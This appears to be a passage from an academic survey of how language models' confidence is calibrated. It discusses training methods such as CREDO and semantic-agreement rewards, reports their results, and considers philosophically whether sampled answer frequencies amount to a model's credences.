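Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models stating their confidence as text use only a handful of different numbers, so right and wrong answers often share the same one. Training with RLCR did not spread the numbers out. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and reads the confidence from the tokens' relative probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Because the model doesn't sample this value, ordinary gradient descent can train it directly. As in DCPO, the target mixes the answer's correctness with the group's success rate. But CREDO uses a squared loss, which avoids the overconfidence that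 DCPO's absolute difference favoured in the earlier example. In their experiments on mathematics and code, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

### Rewarding agreement between correct answers

Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) changes the distribution of the answers themselves. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sample eight responses to each training question and compare every pair for meaning. A correct response earns the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong response earns the share that disagree with it. In symbols, the reward for response j is

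c_j · a_j + (1 − c_j)(1 − a_j),

where c_j is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, and a_j is the share of the others that agree. Training adds this to the ordinary correctness reward, with a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose five of the eight responses are correct, two share a wrong answer and one gives a different wrong answer. The agreement reward is 4/7 for each correct response, 6/7 for each of the two that share an error and 1 for the response with the other wrong answer. With a weight of 1, the totals are 1.57, 0.86 and 1, respectively.

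The agreement reward cannot raise accuracy on its own, because eight different wrong answers earn as much as eight matching correct ones. On a hard question, it can discourage the right answer. If one response is correct and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the correct one earns 0 and the others earn 1 each. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with this reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 19% to about 3%. Adding the correctness reward only partly offsets this. With the agreement reward at its final weight of 1.2, the lone correct response earns a total of 1, while each wrong response earns 1.2. This may be why accuracy on HotpotQA rose less with CSR than with the correctness reward alone.

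They trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on new questions from HotpotQA and three other datasets. The confidence was exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy of 16 samples. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Model | ECE at start | ECE after RLVR | ECE after CSR | AUROC at start | AUROC after RLVR | AUROC after CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
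| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

RLVR barely changed the average calibration error. The paper introduces RLVR as a cause of miscalibration, but the starting models were already miscalibrated, even though the tables call them "Base". CSR improved both ECE and AUROC for every model, but its lead over methods that train stated confidence was sometimes small. One such method, Rewarding Doubt, reached an ECE of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.802 on Mistral, although that model also began declining to answer many questions.

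The score in these experiments is exp(−SE), where SE is semantic entropy, rather than a cluster mass. If the top answer has 60% of the samples and ten others have 4% each, the semantic confidence is 0.60, but exp(−SE) is only 0.20. The ECE also compares the score with the average accuracy of the samples, not the accuracy of the top answer. If each answer's mass in this example equalled its probability of being correct, a single sample would be correct 38% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model with a score of 0.20 could look underconfident. CSR improved calibration under several other ways of scoring the samples, but Yu and colleagues did not report results for plain cluster mass.

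### Recovering a signal or creating one

CSR teaches wrong answers to scatter, so the spread of answers after training is partly a new behaviour. The training does not aim at matching frequencies either. Suppose the model gives its best answer in a share m of samples and scatters the rest over different wrong answers, and the best answer is right with probability p. With a weight of 1, a sample with the best answer earns an average of

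1 + m(2p − 1),

while a scattered one earns 1. If p is above 0.5, training favours giving the best answer every time, and if p is below 0.5, it favours scattering. This calculation ignores GRPO's normalization and assumes that the model cannot tell which questions it has right. In that idealized case, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would end up in every sample. A question with two plausible answers at 40% each would produce a spread of unlikely ones, and the samples would no longer show which alternatives were plausible.

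Still, a model can vary its answers more on the new questions it is likely to get wrong only if something in it distinguishes those questions from others. CSR trained the models only on HotpotQA, but AUROC also rose on the other three datasets for all three models. This suggests that the training used a general signal the models already had.

Another result from Yu and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier, to predict correctness from the similarities among each model's samples. On the starting models, its calibration errors were 0.029 for Llama, 0.115 for Qwen and 0.039 for Mistral. After CSR, they were 0.031, 0.061 and 0.028. For Llama and Mistral, a classifier trained on correctness labels was therefore enough for good calibration without retraining the language model. CSR mostly improved discrimination for these two models, raising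 AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79 for Llama and from 0.66 to 0.71 for Mistral. For Qwen, it considerably improved both calibration and discrimination.

A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would compare each model's cluster masses after CSR with those of its true base model on the same questions. If training recovers the original uncertainty, the two should match on each question, including on the second-place answers.

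### Accuracy, labels and sampling

The repairs differ in what they need beforehand and in how much work each new question takes:

| Repair | Correctness labels | Retrains the model | Extra work per new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA (Luo and colleagues) | none | no | none |
| *BaseCal*, re-scoring | none | no | one pass through the base model |
| *BaseCal*, linear map | none | no | one small calculation |
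| Pooled agreement (Zollo and colleagues) | none | no | none |
| RLCR and its variants | every training question | yes | a few tokens |
| CSR (Yu and colleagues) | every training question | yes | 16 samples and 120 comparisons |

Retraining can reduce a model's accuracy, though often only slightly, whereas the methods that leave the model unchanged cannot. CSR's average accuracy over the four datasets was 1.8 percentage points below RLVR's for Llama, 1.0 below for Qwen and about equal for Mistral. CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model stayed within 2.1 points of the most accurate method. Jin and colleagues, who retrain models to spread their token probabilities more widely, report a larger loss in one case. Their method reduced a Mistral model's calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

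Most of CSR's comparisons can be made with less computation. When Yu and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a measure of word overlap, the average calibration error changed by no more than 0.01. AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06, mainly on questions with long answers, where two sentences can have the same meaning but different wording.

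## Whether a calibrated cluster mass is a credence

Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" a cluster mass of 0.62, and its top answers with that mass are right 62% of the time. People who agree on every reliability diagram can still disagree about whether the 0.62 is the model's credence, meaning how sure it is of its answer.

The cluster mass can be interpreted in three ways. On the identity reading, the mass is the model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. On the evidence reading, the model has a credence and the mass is a sign of it, much as hesitation is a sign of doubt in a person. On the text reading, the mass only estimates how a text containing the question would continue, and the model need not have any credence about Australia's capital.

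### What a credence has to do

The philosopher Frank Ramsey linked degrees of belief to action in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He held that people choose the action they think will lead to the greatest sum of good (Tang 2025, *Ramsey's Reliabilism*). Someone who is 62% sure about Canberra, and cares only about winning points, should accept a bet that wins or loses one point. They should refuse a bet that wins one point or loses two, because by their own estimate the second bet loses 0.14 points on average.

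Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two views of how credences relate to choices. Behaviourists take a credence to be a number derivable from an agent's consistent choices, while mentalists take it to be a real mental state that causes those choices, together with the agent's desires. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean a mental state. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, whose statements match their internal states, and a calibrated score alone would not achieve that because, as Lin and colleagues had noted, a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

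*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* follows Ramsey in representing beliefs by a single probability measure P over possible states of the world. Let A(x) be the answer that is correct for question x in a given state. The identity reading then says that

π(k | x) = P(A(x) = k)

for every question x and every meaning class k. This is a strong claim, because one measure has to fit all the questions. If the mass of "Canberra" is 0.62, the model should also give "yes" 62% when someone asks whether Canberra is the capital. Rewording the question should change nothing. Cluster mass adds up different wordings of the answer, but it does nothing about the wording of the question, and Keeling and Street point out that models do give different probabilities after equivalent questions.

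The masses for a single question always add up to 1, so their coherence is no evidence of belief. Credences must also cohere across questions, which a calibration measurement doesn't test.

### From repeated answers to credences

Keeling and Street discuss inferring a model's confidence from how often it repeats an answer. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies when asked who directed *Fight Club*, researchers might infer that it is about 95% confident in that answer. One problem is that the user can change how often the model gives the answer by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. A credence would presumably be stored in the model's weights, which these settings do not change.

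Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by sampling at temperature 1, the usual value in training, without excluding any tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while several of the studies of reasoning models used lower temperatures. But avoiding distortion only ensures that the frequencies reflect the model's own distribution. Keeling and Street find no positive reason to think this distribution reveals a credence, though they leave open that someone might supply one.

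They also consider reading a credence from the probability of "yes" and its synonyms, divided by the total for all forms of "yes" and "no". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a definition of the same form:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent to p when someone asks whether p is the case, and ds(p) is the total for replies that dissent. Dividing by the sum removes replies that avoid the question.

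Keeling and Street object that replies such as "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude to the proposition. If a model gives "yes" 30%, "no" 10%, "probably" 50% and "unlikely" 10%, the formula yields 0.75 and ignores 60% of the probability. Including the hedged replies would require combining the probability of each reply with the confidence it expresses, and there is no obvious way to do this. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges on purpose, so that they can ask whether a model's hedging matches its credence. This would be impossible if the hedges helped to define the credence.

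Cluster mass also ignores hedges. The collapsing function reduces "Possibly Canberra" and "Certainly Canberra" to the same answer, so a model that replied "Possibly Canberra" every time would have a semantic confidence of 1. This probably matters little for base models, whose prompts contain five plain answers to imitate, but more for tuned models, which hedge more freely.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that a pretrained model has any beliefs for such a formula to measure. They grant that its internal states may represent the world, but argue that a belief must also have truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A pretrained model's internal states serve their purpose if they help predict text. Even a detailed internal model of the world would be no worse for being false if it predicted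 the text better.

Later training can change this standard. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if human feedback rewards truthful answers, truthfulness can become part of what the internal states are for, and those states may then be beliefs. Deliberately pretraining on true text, or connecting the model to the world through perception, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that human raters reward answers they believe, which are not always true.

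If they are right, calibration is a poor guide to belief, because base models, whose cluster masses match frequencies best, generally have no beliefs, and the tuned models that might have them are often badly calibrated.

### Whether calibration supplies the missing rationale

Three of the earlier findings about base models nevertheless suggest that cluster mass is related to belief. Answers with more cluster mass are more often correct. The calibration hardly depends on how the answer is worded, as we would expect if cluster mass attached to propositions. The model can also often predict the cluster mass before answering, so it is not just an accident of how each reply unfolds.

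The match with frequencies matters because many philosophers consider calibration a mark of good credences. Ramsey gives the example of a person who always moves from the opinion that a toadstool is yellow to some degree of belief that it is unwholesome. He says the best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He judges the habit by this standard and calls a single degree of belief reasonable if it comes from a good habit.

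Tang reconstructs the reason, which again concerns action. Suppose someone is 70% sure of each of many claims, but only half of them are true. If a bet wins 0.6 points when a claim is true and loses one point when it is false, this person expects to gain 0.12 points per bet on average but loses 0.20. A person whose credences match the frequencies avoids such mistakes in the long run.

However, Ramsey's standard distinguishes good credences from bad ones, and it applies only to things that are already credences. A printed table of how often it rains each month can be perfectly calibrated without having any credences about rain. Hofweber and colleagues make the same point with tracks in snow, which can teach a person about the local wildlife even though the snow has no knowledge of it.

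The self-prediction result comes closer to the rationale Keeling and Street are looking for, because it concerns something inside the model. But the model only has to predict its own answer, not the correct one. Someone might know that they tend to say "Sydney" three times in ten without regarding that frequency as their degree of belief. A tuned model that always gives the same answer can predict it perfectly, however doubtful the answer is. To support the identity reading, one would have to show that the same internal quantity also guides the model's other judgments and choices.

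### The forecaster who reports the base rate

Tang considers the proposal that a degree of belief is justified if a calibrated process produced it. This proposal faces a well-known counterexample. A weather forecaster knows that it rains on 70% of days in Bali, so she announces a 70% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but she ignores the evidence about each particular day, such as the season and the clouds.

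A language model could do the same by giving every top answer a mass equal to its own overall accuracy, but base models generally don't. Their confidences vary, and a calibrated model that gives some answers 0.9 and others 0.3 must be right more often on the answers it gives 0.9.

The forecaster only has to assign a probability to a fixed proposition, that it will rain today, and knowing the climate is enough for that. The model also has to produce the answer. Information about how often people answer questions about capitals correctly is not enough for it to name the right capital 70% of the time, because that information doesn't indicate which city to name. A high, calibrated mass on an open question therefore requires information about that question.

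The cluster mass could still be a base rate for a kind of question. A model might give every top answer about capitals 0.9 and every top answer about birthdays 0.1, and be calibrated on both, without judging how secure each answer is. Tang's repair of the calibration account helps identify such cases. On this account, a credence of 0.7 is justified if claims held on the same grounds are true about 70% of the time, and if the person has no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. A forecaster who gives the base rate of rain and ignores the clouds fails the second condition, because the clouds are fuller grounds.

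A language model's internal activations might contain fuller grounds for a credence than its cluster mass reflects. To test this, one could train a classifier on the activations to separate right from wrong answers among those with a mass of 0.7. If it found one group that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 50% of the time, the mass would be leaving out information in the activations. Recovery methods can get better calibrated confidences from tuned models' activations than from their outputs, which suggests that this happens in tuned models. For base models, the difference in accuracy between the two groups would indicate how far cluster mass falls short of a well-grounded credence.

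### A crowd of imagined authors

Pretraining text comes from a great many people, and a model that predicts it has to allow for who might be writing. In the simplest version of the text reading, the mass is an average over possible authors a:

π(k | x) = Σ p(a | x) · p(k | x, a).

A mass of 0.7 on Canberra could mean that each likely author is unsure and would write "Canberra" 70% of the time. It could also mean that 70% of the likely authors are certain of Canberra and the other 30% are certain of Sydney. In the second case, the mass measures disagreement between people, none of whom has a credence of 0.7.

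Calibration counts against the crudest form of this view. Suppose that on every question 70% of authors give the right answer and the rest all give the same wrong one. A model that copied these proportions would have a confidence of 0.7, but its top answer would always be right, so it would be underconfident by 30 percentage points. For the model to be well calibrated, the majority answer would have to be wrong on 30% of the questions where 70% of authors agree, and there is no reason why disagreement between authors should generally follow that pattern.

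A better version of the text reading explains the calibration. The prompt contains five correctly solved examples, which suggest that the author of the text is reliable, so the model has to predict what a reliable author would write next. If it cannot predict whether such an author would give "Canberra" or "Sydney" as Australia's capital, its uncertainty about the text has the same source as uncertainty about the fact. In practice, a good prediction of a reliable author's answer is as useful as a good judgment about which city is the capital.

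A credence and a prediction of the text could still differ if the prompt changed. Five examples with wrong answers would suggest a careless author but give no evidence about Australia. A credence about its capital should therefore stay the same, while a prediction of the text should shift towards Sydney. A large shift in the cluster mass would refute the identity reading but not the evidence reading, since a model with a stable belief could still write as someone who gets things wrong.

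Widespread falsehoods are weaker evidence than they seem about whether a cluster's mass is a credence. If most texts repeat a misconception, a base model may give it a mass of 0.8, but a person who had read only those texts might also be 80% sure of it. Whether the 0.8 is accurate depends on the reading, since it may be exactly right as a prediction of text but is far from the truth as a degree of belief.

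Wagner and Abend (2025) give a general reason for caution in *Express Your Doubts*. They argue that estimating a distribution of text and predicting the best response call for different output probabilities. Neither kind has to be the probability of an event in the world. They recommend that models state the probabilities of events explicitly in their output.

### Credences that are not calibrated

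The objections so far show that something can be calibrated without being a credence. A credence can also be badly calibrated, although a coherent believer often expects to be calibrated. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who assigns coherent probabilities to a sequence of events, one after another, and updates by Bayes' rule. He proves that this forecaster expects to be well calibrated in the long run. Dawid says the theorem has "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". Real forecasters are often badly calibrated, but a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being badly calibrated in the long run.

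The result depends on feedback, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. Forecasters who know the outcomes of all previous events always expect to be calibrated. When forecasters lack that knowledge and the order of the events makes no difference to them, they expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

For example, suppose someone takes 100 answers from an old almanac and thinks there is a 70% chance that all of them are right and a 30% chance that all of them are wrong. Their credence in each answer is 0.7, and these credences are coherent. Yet they know that the share of right answers will be 0% or 100%, so they know their credences won't be calibrated.

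A language model is in much the same position during a calibration test. Researchers ask it each question separately and keep its weights fixed, so it gets no feedback on its other answers. If many of its answers rest on a shared source or misconception, they may all be wrong together, and sensible credences could then look badly miscalibrated. Poor calibration on a dataset of misconceptions is therefore not evidence that a model lacks credences.

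### Belief and answering policy

The same distinction matters for tuned models. Imagine a quiz contestant who is 70% sure that the answer is Canberra and scores a point only for a correct reply. If she is asked the question 50 times, she should say "Canberra" every time, even though her credence is still 0.7. The frequency of her answers reflects her answering policy, the rule by which she turns beliefs into replies.

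A tuned model may be like the contestant. In the 70/30 example, rewarding correctness made the model's outputs overconfident, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost a calibrated belief or acquired an overconfident one.

A model sampled at temperature 0 gives the same answer every time, but nobody would conclude that it has become certain. In the idealized calculation, preference training with a penalty strength of 1 affects a choice between two single-token answers in the same way as halving the temperature. If changing the temperature leaves a model's beliefs unchanged, a change in its weights with the same effect on its answers might too.

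If this defence of tuned models is right, their cluster mass no longer measures credence. A contestant who always gives her favourite answer behaves the same way whether she is 51% or 99% sure. With ten plausible answers, a credence slightly above 0.1 could be enough for her to give the same answer every time. Samples from a model that answers this way would show which answer has the highest credence, but almost nothing about how high that credence is.

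If, as the defence holds, an answering policy affects how a model's beliefs become outputs after reward training, base models may have such a policy too. A person who was 70% sure the answer was "Canberra" would not normally say "Canberra" in 70% of replies and "Sydney" in the rest, since that would lower their score. Cluster mass can equal credence only for an agent whose policy is to give each answer with a probability equal to its credence in that answer.

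The training objective gives some reason to expect such a match in base models. Log loss is lowest when the model's token probabilities match the true ones, and the sampling software only afterwards uses them to draw an answer at random. A base model's probabilities are therefore more like a weather forecaster's forecasts than a contestant's choices. After training for reward, the same probabilities determine how often the model acts in each way, and they no longer have to be honest forecasts. Keeling and Street prefer temperature 1 because training used it, but that does not make the probabilities honest forecasts again.

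Anyone who claims that a tuned model's belief is still calibrated needs evidence beyond its sampled answers. Otherwise the defence could excuse any degree of overconfidence. Internal activations can still contain useful information about doubt. But in the comparison with and without chat templates, the tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models when judging whether an answer was true. This measure is close to the one that Hofweber and colleagues propose. If those judgments do express credences, post-training made the credences themselves less accurate, and an answering policy cannot fully explain the loss of calibration.

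### Beliefs inferred from many outputs

Ramsey's link between belief and action suggests looking instead for one degree of belief that explains many kinds of output. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test this on nine models, with 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

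For each case, a model answers 16 prompts. In three, it estimates how likely the event is, as a number, a range or a point on a verbal scale. In the other 13, it makes a decision. Four of these state a probability threshold, four offer a bet, and four specify how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. The three framings use equivalent thresholds. For example, a rule to act if the probability is at least 33.3% corresponds to a bet that wins two points or loses one, and to a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm.

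Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all the replies to a case. The stated probability varies randomly around z, and the probability of a decision follows

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)) and β is positive. A higher z must therefore make action more likely. They estimate z from some of a model's replies and use it to predict the others.

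For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the replies. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions. The method also worked when Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two framings and predicted the third. Weaker models were much less predictable, and many were more reluctant to act when a decision was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this extra reluctance.

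The inferred number guides action in the way Ramsey described, which is better evidence of something like credence than calibration is. Asking a model for a single probability may also be a practical way to measure credence, since in the best models that one answer provided over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of replies.

The study gives a limited answer to our question because it covers only yes-or-no questions and one-off decisions, and it doesn't measure cluster mass or compare tuned models with their base versions. The prompts also ask for reasoning before each reply, so a capable model could write down a probability and then apply the stated rule. Its replies would then be consistent because it estimates similar probabilities each time, and it could do that without a stored belief. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that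 the models have beliefs.

They also ask whether a belief belongs to the model or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text in its context. They had two models write five lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases of each kind, then sampled five stated probabilities after each line. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities within a case came from which line of reasoning the model had written.

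In a reasoning model, an answer can have a cluster mass of 0.6 even though every line of reasoning ends in near certainty, so no single run ends up 60% sure. The 0.6 describes how often the model's reasoning reaches that answer, which may or may not match a credence the model has before it starts to reason.

Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to test the evidence reading directly by turning the same cases into open questions, sampling many replies and checking whether z predicts the cluster masses. Doing this for a base model and its tuned version would be harder, since base models don't reliably follow instructions about bets and thresholds. Solved examples in the prompt might make it possible.

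### Which reading fits which model

The text reading fits base models that answer directly. Their training explains why their cluster masses are good predictions of what a reliable author would write, and what such an author writes on ordinary factual questions is usually true. People can therefore use a calibrated mass of 0.7 to set their own credence without deciding whether the model has one. If base models have credences, cluster mass is a plausible sign of them, because training with log loss does not reward distorting it.

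When a base model writes out its reasoning, a cluster's mass mainly reflects how often the model's solutions reach the same result. The underconfidence on mathematics shows that this frequency can be far below the chance that the leading answer is right, so even the interpretation of the mass as evidence is weak here.

The case for credences is stronger in capable tuned models, because one inferred number can explain both their statements and their decisions. A limited form of the evidence reading fits these models best. Widely scattered answers are a sign of doubt, but unanimous answers are not a reliable sign of certainty, because a reward for correctness produces unanimity whether or not the model is certain. Such a model's stated probabilities, checked against its decisions, measure its beliefs better than the frequency of its answers does.
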